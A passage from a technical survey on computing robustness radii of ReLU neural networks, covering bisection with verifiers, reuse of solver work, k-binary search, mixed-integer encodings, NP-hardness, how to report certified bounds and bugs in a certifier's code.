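Basic bisection lowers b only to the midpoint after an "unsafe" answer. If the counterexample is closer to x0 than the midpoint is, b can drop further, to the counterexample's distance from x0. Even if the counterexample lies on the edge of the ball, the search can find a closer violation by running the network at points on the straight line between x0 and the counterexample. Each run takes far less time than a call to the verifier.

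For Model A, the first call at 1.5 might return the counterexample x = 1.5. Pulling it inwards gives a violation at 1.2501, where the output is just over 2. The search can then test a distance just under 0.01 below this violation, such as 1.2402, instead of the next midpoint. This second call returns "safe", so the search reaches a precision of 0.01 in two calls instead of nine.

This shortcut can fail when the nearest violation lies in another direction. For the V-shaped network, with input 1 and τ = 2, a counterexample above the original input can be moved in to just over x = 3, a distance of just over 2. The true radius is 1.75, so a test just below 2 returns "unsafe", with a new counterexample on the other side of the input. Moving that one in gives a distance just over 1.75, and one more test completes the search. With hundreds of inputs there are many more directions, and the search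 could go through a long series of slightly closer counterexamples. Switching to the midpoint after one or two failures prevents this.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses an attack to find an adversarial example, then runs a verifier at the example's exact distance from the original input, without bisection. The aim is to expose rounding errors. Because the adversarial example lies on the edge of the ball being checked, a "safe" answer must be wrong.

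### Reusing work between calls

Each call checks the same network and the same x0 at a different distance, but most verifiers reuse nothing from earlier calls. Elsaleh and colleagues save conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that branch and bound has proved no counterexample can have. For example, a conflict might be unit 3 active and unit 7 inactive. A conflict still holds in any smaller ball, because the smaller ball contains no new inputs. It may not hold in a larger ball, so they pass conflicts only from larger distances to smaller ones.

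The test used 1,000 handwritten digits and a network with two layers of 256 units, with a target precision of 0.001 for the label radii. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The search finished within the time limit for 185 images, up from 160, so more than 80% remained unfinished in both cases.

The order of queries in a bisection limits how much this method can save. After a "safe" answer, every later query is at a larger distance, so the conflicts from that proof never apply again. Only conflicts from "unsafe" and unfinished queries carry over, and an "unsafe" query stops as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample. On average, the verifier recorded 107 conflicts per image, but they ruled out a case or fixed a unit only about eight times. The same method gave a larger speed-up of 1.92 times when the verifier repeatedly divided one input region into smaller ones,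 because each later query covered a region inside an earlier one.

In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) start a mixed-integer solver from the search tree and constraints it saved when checking another distance. The solver can also reuse a proof of safety when it checks a larger distance, though some of the saved constraints may no longer hold there and it may have to reopen branches it had closed. In tests on three small digit-recognition networks, again with the label condition, the average time per query for pairs of safe distances fell by 89% to 97%, depending on the network. On the smallest network, it fell from 538 seconds to 16. Another 170 queries that had timed out after an hour finished when the solver started from its saved work on a nearby safe distance.

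By contrast, pairs of unsafe distances took longer with saved work, 731 seconds instead of 142. A bisection could therefore use saved work after "safe" answers and start afresh after "unsafe" ones, although the answer to the next query is not known in advance. The software completed 1,780 pairs of safe distances and crashed on another 67.

These savings may not carry over to the fastest verifiers. A verifier with tighter bounds searches less, so it has less to reuse. The researchers chose the solver, SYMPHONY, because it is open-source and supports this kind of reuse, and they do not present it as state of the art.

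### Which calls take longest

The slowest calls are likely to be those near the true radius. Even loose bounds can prove safety far below it, and an attack soon finds a counterexample far above it because counterexamples are common there. The verifier needs almost exact bounds just below the true radius, where the largest output change is almost τ. Counterexamples exist just above it, but they occupy a tiny part of the ball.

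If this is right, the formula for the number of calls understates the extra time needed for a more precise answer, because bisection's queries move toward the radius, where calls are slow. The last few calls could take longer than all the others together. A slow call can also come early by chance. With U = 2.5, for example, the first query for Model A is at 1.25, which is exactly its radius.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) attribute the many failures on their harder networks to queries near the boundary between safe and unsafe distances. Bosman, Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern. They tested 20 widely spaced distances for each image, then approached the boundary from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query reached the one-hour limit. Of their 798 queries, 474 timed out.

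But many of those time-outs were not near the radius. SYMPHONY has no attack to find counterexamples quickly, and on the deepest of the three networks it found none, although the distances went up to almost 0.4 and the earlier study had put that network's average label radius at about 0.07. Queries stayed slow for this solver even far above the radius, so the expected drop in solving time on the unsafe side depends on having a good attack.

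People who design tests for verifiers also use bisection to find hard queries. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* gives each image its own δ, because a single δ for all images makes some queries easy for every tool and others too hard for any. The designers computed two estimates for each image and placed δ two-thirds of the way from the smaller to the larger. When Zhang and colleagues chose problems for their tool Oliva, they raised δ after a "safe" answer and lowered it after an "unsafe" one, until the verifier had to split the problem into cases. More than half of the resulting problems needed between 50 and 1,000 cases. This supports the idea that queries are easy when δ is very small or very large, but it does not show which δ makes them hardest.

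*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) lists closeness to the boundary as one of five sources of difficulty, along with the looseness of interval bounds, the share of unstable units, the number of linear regions in the ball, and the number of input directions that affect the margin. A larger ball never has fewer unstable units or linear regions, so some of the difficulty grows with δ wherever the radius lies.

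For some networks, repeated checks take little time. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, checked networks whose weights and internal signals take only a few discrete values, which a logic solver can handle directly. The average check took less than 0.2 seconds, including setup, so a nine-call search would typically finish in under two seconds. These networks were less accurate than ordinary ones of the same design, and in some cases much less accurate on photographs.

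### When the verifier gives no answer

An "unknown" or a time-out at the midpoint doesn't show which half contains the radius. Counting it as "safe" would invalidate the lower end, because the search would report a distance nobody has proved safe. Counting it as "unsafe" keeps the lower end valid, but the upper end no longer comes with a counterexample, and the result may be far too low.

Suppose a verifier times out on Model A at every distance between 1.1 and 1.3. The search finds that 1.5 is unsafe and 0.75 is safe, then gets no answer at 1.125. If it treats this as "unsafe", it closes in on 1.1 and appears to have found the radius to within 0.01. A more informative search continues on both sides of the failed query and reports that 1.1 is safe and 1.3 has a counterexample. Narrowing this interval requires a longer time limit or a better verifier, since a smaller η cannot do it.

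Slow queries also delay the search even if they eventually finish, because bisection cannot choose the next distance until it has an answer. Bosman and colleagues (2025) address both problems with k-binary search, which runs k queries at the same time. The method adapts earlier work by Cicalese and colleagues on searches in which answers arrive late or not at all. The k distances divide the interval into k + 1 equal parts. After each answer, the search cancels the queries that have become redundant, which are those at smaller distances if the answer is "safe" and those at larger distances if it is "unsafe". If one query finishes while another is still running, the search starts a new one in the remaining interval.

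With k = 2, the first queries for Model A are at 1, which is safe, and 2, which is unsafe. The next two are at about 1.33 and 1.67, and if 1.33 is unsafe, the query at 1.67 is cancelled. Each round divides the interval by three, so a precision of 0.01 takes six rounds instead of nine. But six rounds can require 12 queries, so the method reduces waiting time while using more computing.

Bosman and colleagues tested it on 12 fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. They allowed 200 candidate distances in the L∞ norm, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and limited each query to one hour on one processor core. The output condition was a correct label, so the radii they found are label radii. Searches with an output tolerance could behave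 differently. The table gives the results for the training images, with averages per image-network pair.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of queries | 12.7 | 11.8 | 28.5 |
| Average elapsed time | 9,781 s | 6,717 s | 4,433 s |
| Average processor time | 10,162 s | 12,750 s | 27,234 s |
| Total queries | 14,547 | 13,516 | 32,646 |
| Timed out | 119 | 191 | 1,677 |
| Ran out of memory | 5,643 | 131 | 86 |
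| Cancelled as redundant | 206 | 1,961 | 15,949 |

Running two queries at once cut the elapsed time by 31% and used 25% more processor time. Running eight cut it by 55% but used 2.7 times as much processor time, and the search cancelled almost half of its queries. With 16, the elapsed time rose again, to 5,878 seconds, because each query had less memory. The search found the same radii in every case.

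Bosman and colleagues favour k = 2 for keeping the number of queries low, but failed queries distort the comparison with k = 1. Ordinary bisection (k = 1) over 200 candidates should take at most eight queries, but it took 12.7 on average, almost entirely because 39% of its queries ran out of memory. This is puzzling, because each query had the most memory when it ran alone. Without the failed and cancelled queries, k = 1 needed about 7.5 answers per search and k = 2 needed about 9.8. On a machine with enough memory, ordinary bisection would probably need fewer queries than k = 2, while k = 2 would still save time.

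Few failed queries affected the final result. With k = 2, across training and test images, failures left a gap between the largest distance proved safe and the smallest distance with a counterexample in 61 of 2,301 searches (just under 3%). In the rest, these two distances were neighbouring candidates, 0.002 apart. A failed query doesn't affect the result if a later answer shows whether that distance is safe. For example, a time-out at 0.051 no longer matters once the search finds a counterexample at 0.041.

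### Harder networks

The results were much worse for larger networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for the convolutional networks and for those that classify traffic signs or photographs, again with one hour per query. They went back to k = 1 because they could not reliably cancel queries running on graphics processors. The next table gives some of their results on test images. "No answers" means that every query for an image failed, and the average interval excludes those images. The smallest possible interval is 0.002 for digits and 0.004 for the others.

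| Network | Training | Failure widened the interval | No answers | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | standard | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Digits, fully connected | adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Digits, convolutional | standard | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Digits, convolutional | adversarial | 99% | 0% | 0.053 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | standard | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
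| Traffic signs, fully connected | adversarial | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| Photographs, convolutional | standard | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| Photographs, convolutional | adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

Failures can widen many intervals by only a small amount. For the adversarially trained fully connected digit network, they widened almost a third of the intervals, yet the average width was only 0.001 above the minimum. For the adversarially trained convolutional digit network, the average width was more than 26 times the minimum, so the lower end alone could be far below the true radius.

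Adversarial training generally increased the radii but also made them harder to find. On one small digit network, it multiplied the number of timed-out queries by about 60 to 70, depending on the training method. When the radius is larger, queries near the boundary involve larger balls, where more units are unstable and a proof has more cases to cover. On the convolutional traffic-sign networks, the search often could not prove that any distance above zero was safe, even with standard training.

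## Finding the radius by one optimisation, and how hard the problem is

Instead of testing one distance after another, a solver can look directly for the nearest input that changes the output by at least τ:

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to |f(x) − f(x0)| ≥ τ

The absolute value splits this into two problems, one for a rise in the output and one for a fall. For Model A, f(x) = x + 3 · ReLU(x − 1), with x0 = 0 and τ = 2, the two distances are 1.25 and 2. The smaller distance, 1.25, is the solution and also the radius. The solver returns the input along with the distance, so an engineer can see which combination of sensor errors changes the output by τ.

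### When the minimum is smaller than the radius

Like Ali and colleagues' formula for computer schedules, the minimisation finds where the output change first reaches τ, not where it first exceeds τ. Requiring a change of more than τ would not help, because there is usually no nearest input that produces one. In Model A, every input just above 1.25 produces such a change, and there is always another input closer to 1.25 that does too.

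For a continuous model, the minimum equals the radius unless the worst-case error stays at exactly τ over a range of distances. This happens with

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 3)

which rises to 1 at x = 1, stays there until x = 3, and then rises again. With x0 = 0 and τ = 1, the minimum is 1 but the radius is 3. With τ = 0.99 both are 0.99, and with τ = 1.01 both are 3.01.

The minimum is never larger than the radius, since every distance below the minimum is safe. To check whether the minimum is smaller than the radius, one can solve the problem again with a slightly larger tolerance, which always gives a distance of at least r(τ). In this example the two runs give 1 and 3.01, and the large gap reveals the flat stretch. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so the minimum and the radius can differ at only finitely many tolerances.

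### The big-M encoding

The mixed-integer encoding for checking a single distance also works for this minimisation. It gives each unit y = ReLU(z) a 0-or-1 variable a and uses a lower and an upper bound on z. The simplest version, known as big-M, replaces both bounds with one large constant M, at least as large as z can ever be in either direction. The two conditions that involve a then become:

- y ≤ M · a
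- y ≤ z + M · (1 − a)

Any sufficiently large M gives the right answer, but a needlessly large one slows the solver. While the solver allows a to be a fraction, it gets only a lower bound on the distance, and it splits the problem into cases if that bound is not good enough.

Suppose an attack on Model A has found the violation at x = 1.5. The search then only has to cover inputs from −1.5 to 1.5, where z = x − 1 lies between −2.5 and 0.5. With M = 2.5, a fractional value of a allows y to be 0.75 at x = 0. The relaxed output there is 2.25, so the solver cannot rule out a violation at distance zero. Using the separate bounds −2.5 and 0.5 instead of a single M limits y to (x + 1.5)/6, and the relaxed output does not reach 2 until x = 0.83. This puts the radius between 0.83 and 1.5 before any splitting. One split then shows that the radius is 1.25, because no violation exists with the unit inactive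 and the nearest one with the unit active is at 1.25.

A solver that runs out of time still returns an interval for the radius, as bisection does. The L2 distance makes the objective quadratic, which some mixed-integer solvers can handle.

### A bound for a whole classifier

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) uses the big-M encoding to compute a bound that does not depend on a chosen x0. For each class m and a chosen confidence factor α, the bound covers every input for which the network gives m a probability at least α times that of any other class. For a chosen number of classes k, the bound Φₘ is the largest value for which no perturbation of these inputs with an L1 size below Φₘ can make k or more other classes at least as probable as m. The bound for the whole classifier is the smallest Φₘ.

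The solver chooses both the original and the perturbed input, so the program needs a copy of the network for each. The probabilities come from a softmax function, which a linear program cannot express. The program can use score differences instead, because one class is α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by ln α.

Setting α above 1 excludes inputs on the boundary between classes, which would make the bound zero. In the experiments, k was 2, so one other class could overtake m without counting as a violation. The results can therefore be larger than the smallest label radius among the same inputs.

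For a network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden units, Φ for one class was 0.15 at α = 1.1, 0.30 at α = 1.2 and 1.27 at α = 1.7, and each value took less than half a second to compute. For networks with 70 hidden units that drive a car in a highway simulation, the computation took between 86 seconds and 37 minutes per class with 360-fold parallelism. Those runs used α from 2.3 to 78, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes needs a high α to finish. A high α leaves fewer inputs to search and raises the bound, so two networks' bounds are comparable only at the same α.

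For digit classifiers they report only checks of single images at fixed distances, which show how much the solving time depends on M. One query on a network with two layers of 50 units took 478 seconds with M = 10,000 and 187 seconds with values of M from interval arithmetic. It took 35 seconds when they found each unit's bounds by solving a small optimisation over the preceding layers and set the solver to split early layers first. Four queries on a deeper network had timed out after an hour, but finished in about one to two minutes with the same two steps. Some easy queries became slower, from 0.3 seconds to 19.

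### MIPVerify

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduces MIPVerify, a tool that uses separate upper and lower bounds for each unit. It first computes the bounds by interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs to tighten them only for units that might still switch.

The effect of each step was measured by removing it. With every step included, a label check at δ = 0.1 on a digit classifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Skipping the interval arithmetic raised this to 7.8 seconds, and computing the bounds for all possible images instead of only those in the ball raised it to 58. Replacing the separate bounds with a single M raised it to 4,598 seconds, about 1,300 times the original.

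MIPVerify can also minimise the distance to an input with a different label. On two small digit classifiers, it did this 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex in the L∞ norm. The best L∞ radius that the fast proof methods of the time could certify was, on average, less than half the exact minimum MIPVerify found.

Attacks came closer on small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested one strong attack and reported that the distances the attack found were often within 6.6% to 13% of the minimum. Tjeng and colleagues found that projected gradient descent almost always succeeds when the nearest violation is well inside the ball, but much less often when it is close to the edge. This fits the expectation that queries just above the radius are hard for attacks.

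### One optimisation against repeated checks

Strong, Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020). They turned the verifier Marabou into an optimiser, MarabouOpt. An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, but MarabouOpt keeps the best one found so far and discards any case whose bound rules out a better one. They tested it against MIPVerify and against bisection with the unmodified Marabou to a precision of 0.0001, with a limit of two hours per problem. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

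| Problem | Total | Bisection | MarabouOpt | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest input change, collision avoidance | 225 | 123 | 174 | 138 |
| Smallest input change, digits | 200 | 29 | 14 | 61 |
| Worst output, collision avoidance | 180 | 82 | 97 | 90 |
| Worst output, aircraft taxiing | 180 | 120 | 126 | 180 |

In the digit problems, the task is to find the smallest L∞ change that produces a chosen wrong label, and in the collision-avoidance problems, it is to find the smallest change in a single input that breaks a safety property. None of these problems uses an output tolerance around the original prediction.

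MarabouOpt beat bisection on three of the four sets, but bisection solved twice as many of the digit problems. Strong and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. One possible reason is that bounds are looser over larger regions. The digit problems allowed changes of up to 0.05, and bisection began at half of that. If it found a counterexample there, it never had to consider larger changes. MarabouOpt has to bound the whole region until it finds a nearby violation.

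The two optimisers also solved partly different problems. MIPVerify solved 86 problems that no other method solved, MarabouOpt solved 36 such problems, and bisection solved three. Running both optimisers would have solved over 99% of the problems that any method solved.

These results are from 2020, and verifiers have improved greatly since then. Bisection can use a faster verifier immediately, but an optimiser built into one tool gains nothing when a different tool improves, which is why Bosman and colleagues chose a search over direct optimisation in 2025. Direct minimisation is still used as a test problem for mixed-integer methods. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses language models to look for encodings that solvers can handle faster, includes the problem of finding the smallest L1 change that gives an input a chosen wrong label.

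*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of 0-or-1 variables. It expresses each unit's input as p − q, where neither p nor q is negative and at least one of them is zero, so the unit's output is p. With the problem in this form, a solver for smooth nonlinear problems quickly finds a nearby violation, though not necessarily the nearest. A mixed-integer solver then continues the search, using 0-or-1 variables only for units exactly at their switching point, where p and q are both zero.

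On three-layer networks with 894 units, this took 1.3 seconds for digits and 6.0 for small photographs, while a mixed-integer solver using bounds from CROWN took 10.5 and 17.5. These timings do not include a comparison with repeated checks. The faster method is certain to find the true minimum only if the remaining units keep the states from the quick solution. Otherwise, there may be a closer violation, which would make the reported ball unsafe. The measured error was at most 0.004, which Chehade and colleagues describe as negligible. But most of the balls they found for digits had radii below 0.07, so if the error is in the same units, the maximum is more than 5% of a typical radius.

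They also tested a regression network that predicts power flows in a small grid from three inputs. Its outputs had to stay below a limit, which is close to a one-sided tolerance. The full mixed-integer method gave an L∞ radius of 16.2 around one input, compared with 4.5 from a Lipschitz bound. The difference was larger in the L1 norm, where the radii were 47.3 and 4.8.

### A quick estimate along one direction

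It takes much less computation to search along a line from x0, in the direction in which the output changes fastest, for the point where the change reaches τ. Each step runs the network only once. Because a tolerance limits both increases and decreases in the output, one search follows the gradient upwards and another follows it downwards.

The search returns the distance to a real violation, so it can overestimate the radius but cannot underestimate it. Consider a model with two inputs, f(a, b) = a + 4 · ReLU(b − 0.1), with both inputs at 0 and τ = 2. Near this point the output depends only on a, so the search moves along a and stops at a distance of 2. The nearest violation is 0.58 away in the L2 norm and mostly changes b.

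Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to the label radius in the L2 norm. A line can cross the boundary several times, so they first halved the search distance repeatedly to find a close crossing, then located it by bisection. Their method ran the network about 17 times for each class, while the most thorough attack in the comparison needed 30,000 to 51,000 evaluations. For inputs fairly close to a boundary, the average estimate was 25% above the shortest distance found by any of the stronger attacks for images of digits, and 71% above it for small photographs. Those attacks can overestimate the radius too, so the true errors may be larger.

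Brau and colleagues proved that the estimate is at most twice the true distance if the classifier is smooth and the input is close enough to the boundary. Dividing the estimate by 2 would then give a certified radius. Nobody can compute how close is close enough, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from data. On two of their four data sets, attacks still found a few violations of the bound. The method is useful for choosing the upper end of a bisection, but it does not prove that any distance is safe.

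### Why a single query is hard

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete when the input region and the output condition are linear. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence, here the counterexample, is enough to confirm a "yes" quickly. It is also complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it, and a proof would settle the P versus NP question.

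The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes this clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The sum over n clauses is n only if every clause is true.

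The network also has to rule out inputs such as 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) reaches its maximum of 0.1 only at 0 and 1. The published proof uses a similar expression but only requires it to lie between 0 and its maximum, which holds for every x in the range. Requiring the expression to equal its maximum fixes the proof.

The same construction covers the output tolerance in r(τ). The network adds up all the clause values and all the extra expressions, subtracts n, and applies one last ReLU. Its output is 0 when every input is 0.5. Within an L∞ distance of 0.5 from that point, the output can rise to 0.1 times the number of variables only if the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a given output change is possible inside a ball is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT.

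The smallest perturbation is hard even to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the smallest L1 change that alters the label to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of units and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 1,000 units, ln n is about 6.9. The theorem applies to both attacks and fast proof methods, so for some networks even the best of them must be off by roughly this factor or more. It does not cover the L2 or L∞ norm.

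### What makes some networks easier

The difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. In a network with two inputs and one layer of 100 units, each unit switches along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. A linear solver could check every one. With 784 inputs, the same 100 units can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. For a single layer and a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows only as a power of the number of units, with the number of inputs as the exponent.

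A small ball also makes the problem easier, because most units cannot switch inside it. Tjeng and colleagues checked two digit networks of identical design, with 4,804 units each, at δ = 0.1. On an average image, one had 121 units that might switch and took 3.5 seconds, while the other, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 and took 136 seconds. In a photograph classifier with 107,496 units, about 1,900 might switch, and the solver timed out on 0.31% of the images.

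### Why the search adds little to the difficulty

If each query takes at most time T, bisecting from a starting distance U to a precision η takes at most T · ⌈log₂(U/η)⌉. Starting from U = 1, finding the radius to within a millionth takes 20 queries, and so at most 20 times as long as the slowest query.

For a continuous model, a distance δ is safe exactly when δ ≤ r(τ), so we can answer any query by comparing δ with the radius. If we could compute the exact radius quickly, we could therefore answer any query quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

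## What a reported radius guarantees

When the exact radius takes too long to find, researchers report a bound on it instead, and papers often call the bound "the radius" as well. The reported number can be any of these:

- **A proved lower bound**, or certified radius: a distance at which a sound verifier answered "safe".
- **The true value**, r(τ).
- **An upper bound**: the distance to the nearest counterexample that anyone has found.

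*When to Trust AI* notes that incomplete methods compute only lower or upper bounds. The terms papers use do not always make clear whether a number is a bound or the true value. The search procedure in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* labels its output "the maximum safe radius", although it returns the largest distance that the search proved safe. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the "certified lower bound" as the largest distance at which the network is robust, which is the true value.

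### What each number allows a user to conclude

Suppose a verifier has proved that Model A is safe at a distance of 1.2 for τ = 2, and an attack has found a counterexample at 1.3. An engineer whose sensor is never off by more than 1.2 can rely on the output staying within the tolerance. If the sensor can be off by 1.3, the model fails the requirement. If it can be off by 1.24, the engineer can't tell from these two bounds whether the model is safe, but knowing the true radius of 1.25 would show that it is.

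An error larger than a lower bound on the radius may still be harmless. An upper bound doesn't guarantee that smaller errors are safe, however many inputs someone has tested. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) built a two-input network whose output was supposed to stay at or below zero throughout a region. They found no violation on a grid of 40,401 points or at 300 random inputs, but an exact solver then found one in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart. Ordinary training produced a few networks with the same defect, in regions that made up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

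Bounds show that one model has a larger radius than another only if the first model's lower bound is at least as large as the second's upper bound. If one model's radius is between 1.1 and 1.3 and another's is between 1.2 and 1.5, either model could be more robust.

A useful report therefore gives both bounds, along with the conditions under which they hold. For Model A, the five-call bisection would give:

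> At x0 = 0, in the L∞ norm and the sensor's own units, the robustness radius for an output tolerance of 2 is at least 1.21875 and less than 1.3125. The lower bound comes from verifier V, version 1.0, with 60 seconds per query, and assumes exact arithmetic. The upper bound comes from the counterexample x = 1.3125.

A report on a label radius should state the label condition instead of the tolerance. If the upper end is only a distance at which the verifier timed out, the report should state that. It should also state if the guarantee holds only with high probability.

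### A certified radius also depends on the verifier

Wu and colleagues describe the certified lower bound as a measure of both the network's robustness and the verifier's precision. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers has an output that ranges from 0.127 to 0.392, but linear relaxation can only bound it between 0.039 and 0.495, a range 72% wider. A verifier with such loose bounds certifies a smaller radius than the network's true one.

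The comparison can be unfair even when every model is checked with the same verifier, because the verifier's bounds can be looser for one model than for another. For example, let τ = 0.5 and x0 = 0, and consider two models from earlier sections, g(x) = 1.5x and h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). The true radius is 0.33 for g and 0.5 for h. Interval arithmetic is exact for g and certifies 0.33, but it certifies only 0.25 for h, so it ranks the two models in the wrong order.

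*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that complete verification usually gives a radius 1.5 to 5 times larger than even the tightest linear relaxation that treats each unit separately. A radius of 0.02 certified by such a relaxation would then correspond to a true radius of about 0.03 to 0.1. But no fixed correction factor is safe. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that relaxations that handle one layer at a time can have arbitrarily large errors, even if they consider all units in a layer together.

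The transformer experiments in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* show how much the choice of verifier can matter. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The study used ten small ones that classify reviews as positive or negative, with 140 verification tasks for each. Each task was to find the largest L1 distance that the numbers representing one word could move while the verifier could still prove that the label stays the same.

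Transformers compute many products of two varying quantities, and the three verifiers in the comparison differ in how they bound these products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at most x and also at most y. The baseline always uses the same one of these bounds. The second verifier chooses between them by a simple rule. The third uses a mixture, such as 0.3x + 0.7y, and adjusts the proportions step by step to get the best result. Both bounds and any such mixture of them are valid, so all three verifiers are sound.

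On one-layer models, the three methods certified similar radii. On six-layer models, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and the adjusted mixture up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The models were the same throughout, so all of the increase came from the verifier. The experiments give no upper bounds, so the true radii could be larger.

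The better bounds took longer to compute. For the six-layer model trained on film reviews, the average search took 11 seconds with the baseline, 13 with the rule and 974 with the adjusted mixture. The rule also gave smaller radii than the baseline in a few cases, and the adjusted mixture did so once.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in networks with smoothly curved activations. Verifiers enclose each curve between two straight lines, usually chosen to fit well over an overestimate of the unit's input range. The researchers' method, DualApp, also computes an underestimate of the range, by sampling or gradient descent, and uses it to choose lines that fit better over the inputs the unit actually receives. The lines still enclose the curve over the whole overestimated range, so the proof remains valid. On 84 networks, DualApp improved verification results by up to 71%.

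### Failing at one distance and succeeding at a larger one

If a distance is safe, so is every smaller one. But an incomplete verifier may return "unknown" at one distance and "safe" at a larger one, because its bounds can become tighter as the ball grows.

Basic CROWN can behave this way because it uses a fixed rule to choose the lower line of an unstable unit. The line has slope 1 if the unit's input range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) points out that a small change in the input range can therefore change the output bounds a lot.

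The clipped function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows how this happens. Let x0 = 0 and τ = 1.5, and suppose the sensor cannot read below zero, so x ranges from 0 to δ. The output never changes by more than 1, so every δ is safe. ReLU(x) is just x on this range, so only ReLU(x − 1) can need a relaxation. Its input ranges from −1 to δ − 1, so the slope of its lower bounding line switches from 0 to 1 when δ passes 2. With slope 0, the upper bound on f(x) is x, which can be as large as δ. With slope 1, the bound is x − (x − 1) = 1.

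| Distance δ | Slope of lower line | Bound on output change | Answer for τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | none needed | δ | safe |
| above 1, up to 1.5 | 0 | δ | safe |
| above 1.5, up to 2 | 0 | δ | unknown |
| above 2 | 1 | 1 | safe |

A search that starts at distance 1 and doubles it gets "unknown" at 2, then bisects between 1 and 2. It proves the first midpoint, 1.5, safe but gets "unknown" at every later one, so it reports 1.5. A search that starts at 0.6 tests 1.2 and then 2.4, skipping the gap, and continues proving larger distances safe up to the analyst's maximum.

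Both searches return true lower bounds, because a "safe" result from a sound verifier is correct at any distance. But the first search misses most of the radius that the same verifier can prove. Testing a few larger distances after the bisection is a simple precaution. If verification succeeds at one of them, every smaller distance is also safe, including those where it failed. α-CROWN can avoid the gap in this example by choosing slope 1 throughout, though it may leave gaps elsewhere if it stops before finding the best slopes.

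### Errors in the verifier's own code

A lower bound is only as reliable as the program that computed it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a certifier by Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz constants. For each pair of classes, the certifier computes an upper bound L on how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input changes. No perturbation of size up to δ can change the label if the top score leads every other score by more than Lδ, using the L for that pair.

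The program had two bugs, one of which made its computed L far too small for networks with small weights in some layers. To exploit this bug, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This barely changes the correct value of L. At an L2 distance of 1.58, the certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were robust and correctly classified. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

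The other bug made the program certify the label at any distance when all the scores were equal, although the label radius at a tie is zero. Rounding also made the program compute L = 0 for a network with extremely small weights, so it certified every output at every distance.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions, so it has no rounding error. Its estimates of L also approach the correct value from above instead of from below, as the older program's did. This is safer because overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller, while underestimating it can lead the program to certify an unsafe distance.

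At a distance of 0.3, the new program certified 95.74% of the test images for a digit network trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Attacks showed that the share of images that are actually robust at that distance was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Because the program uses exact fractions, it was slow to compute the constants, taking 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for one that classifies small photographs. It then certified each output in about 8 milliseconds.

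The proof covers the certifier's code but treats the neural network as a function on real numbers. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed network rounds its results, but they leave this rounding for later work.

### Rounding in the deployed network

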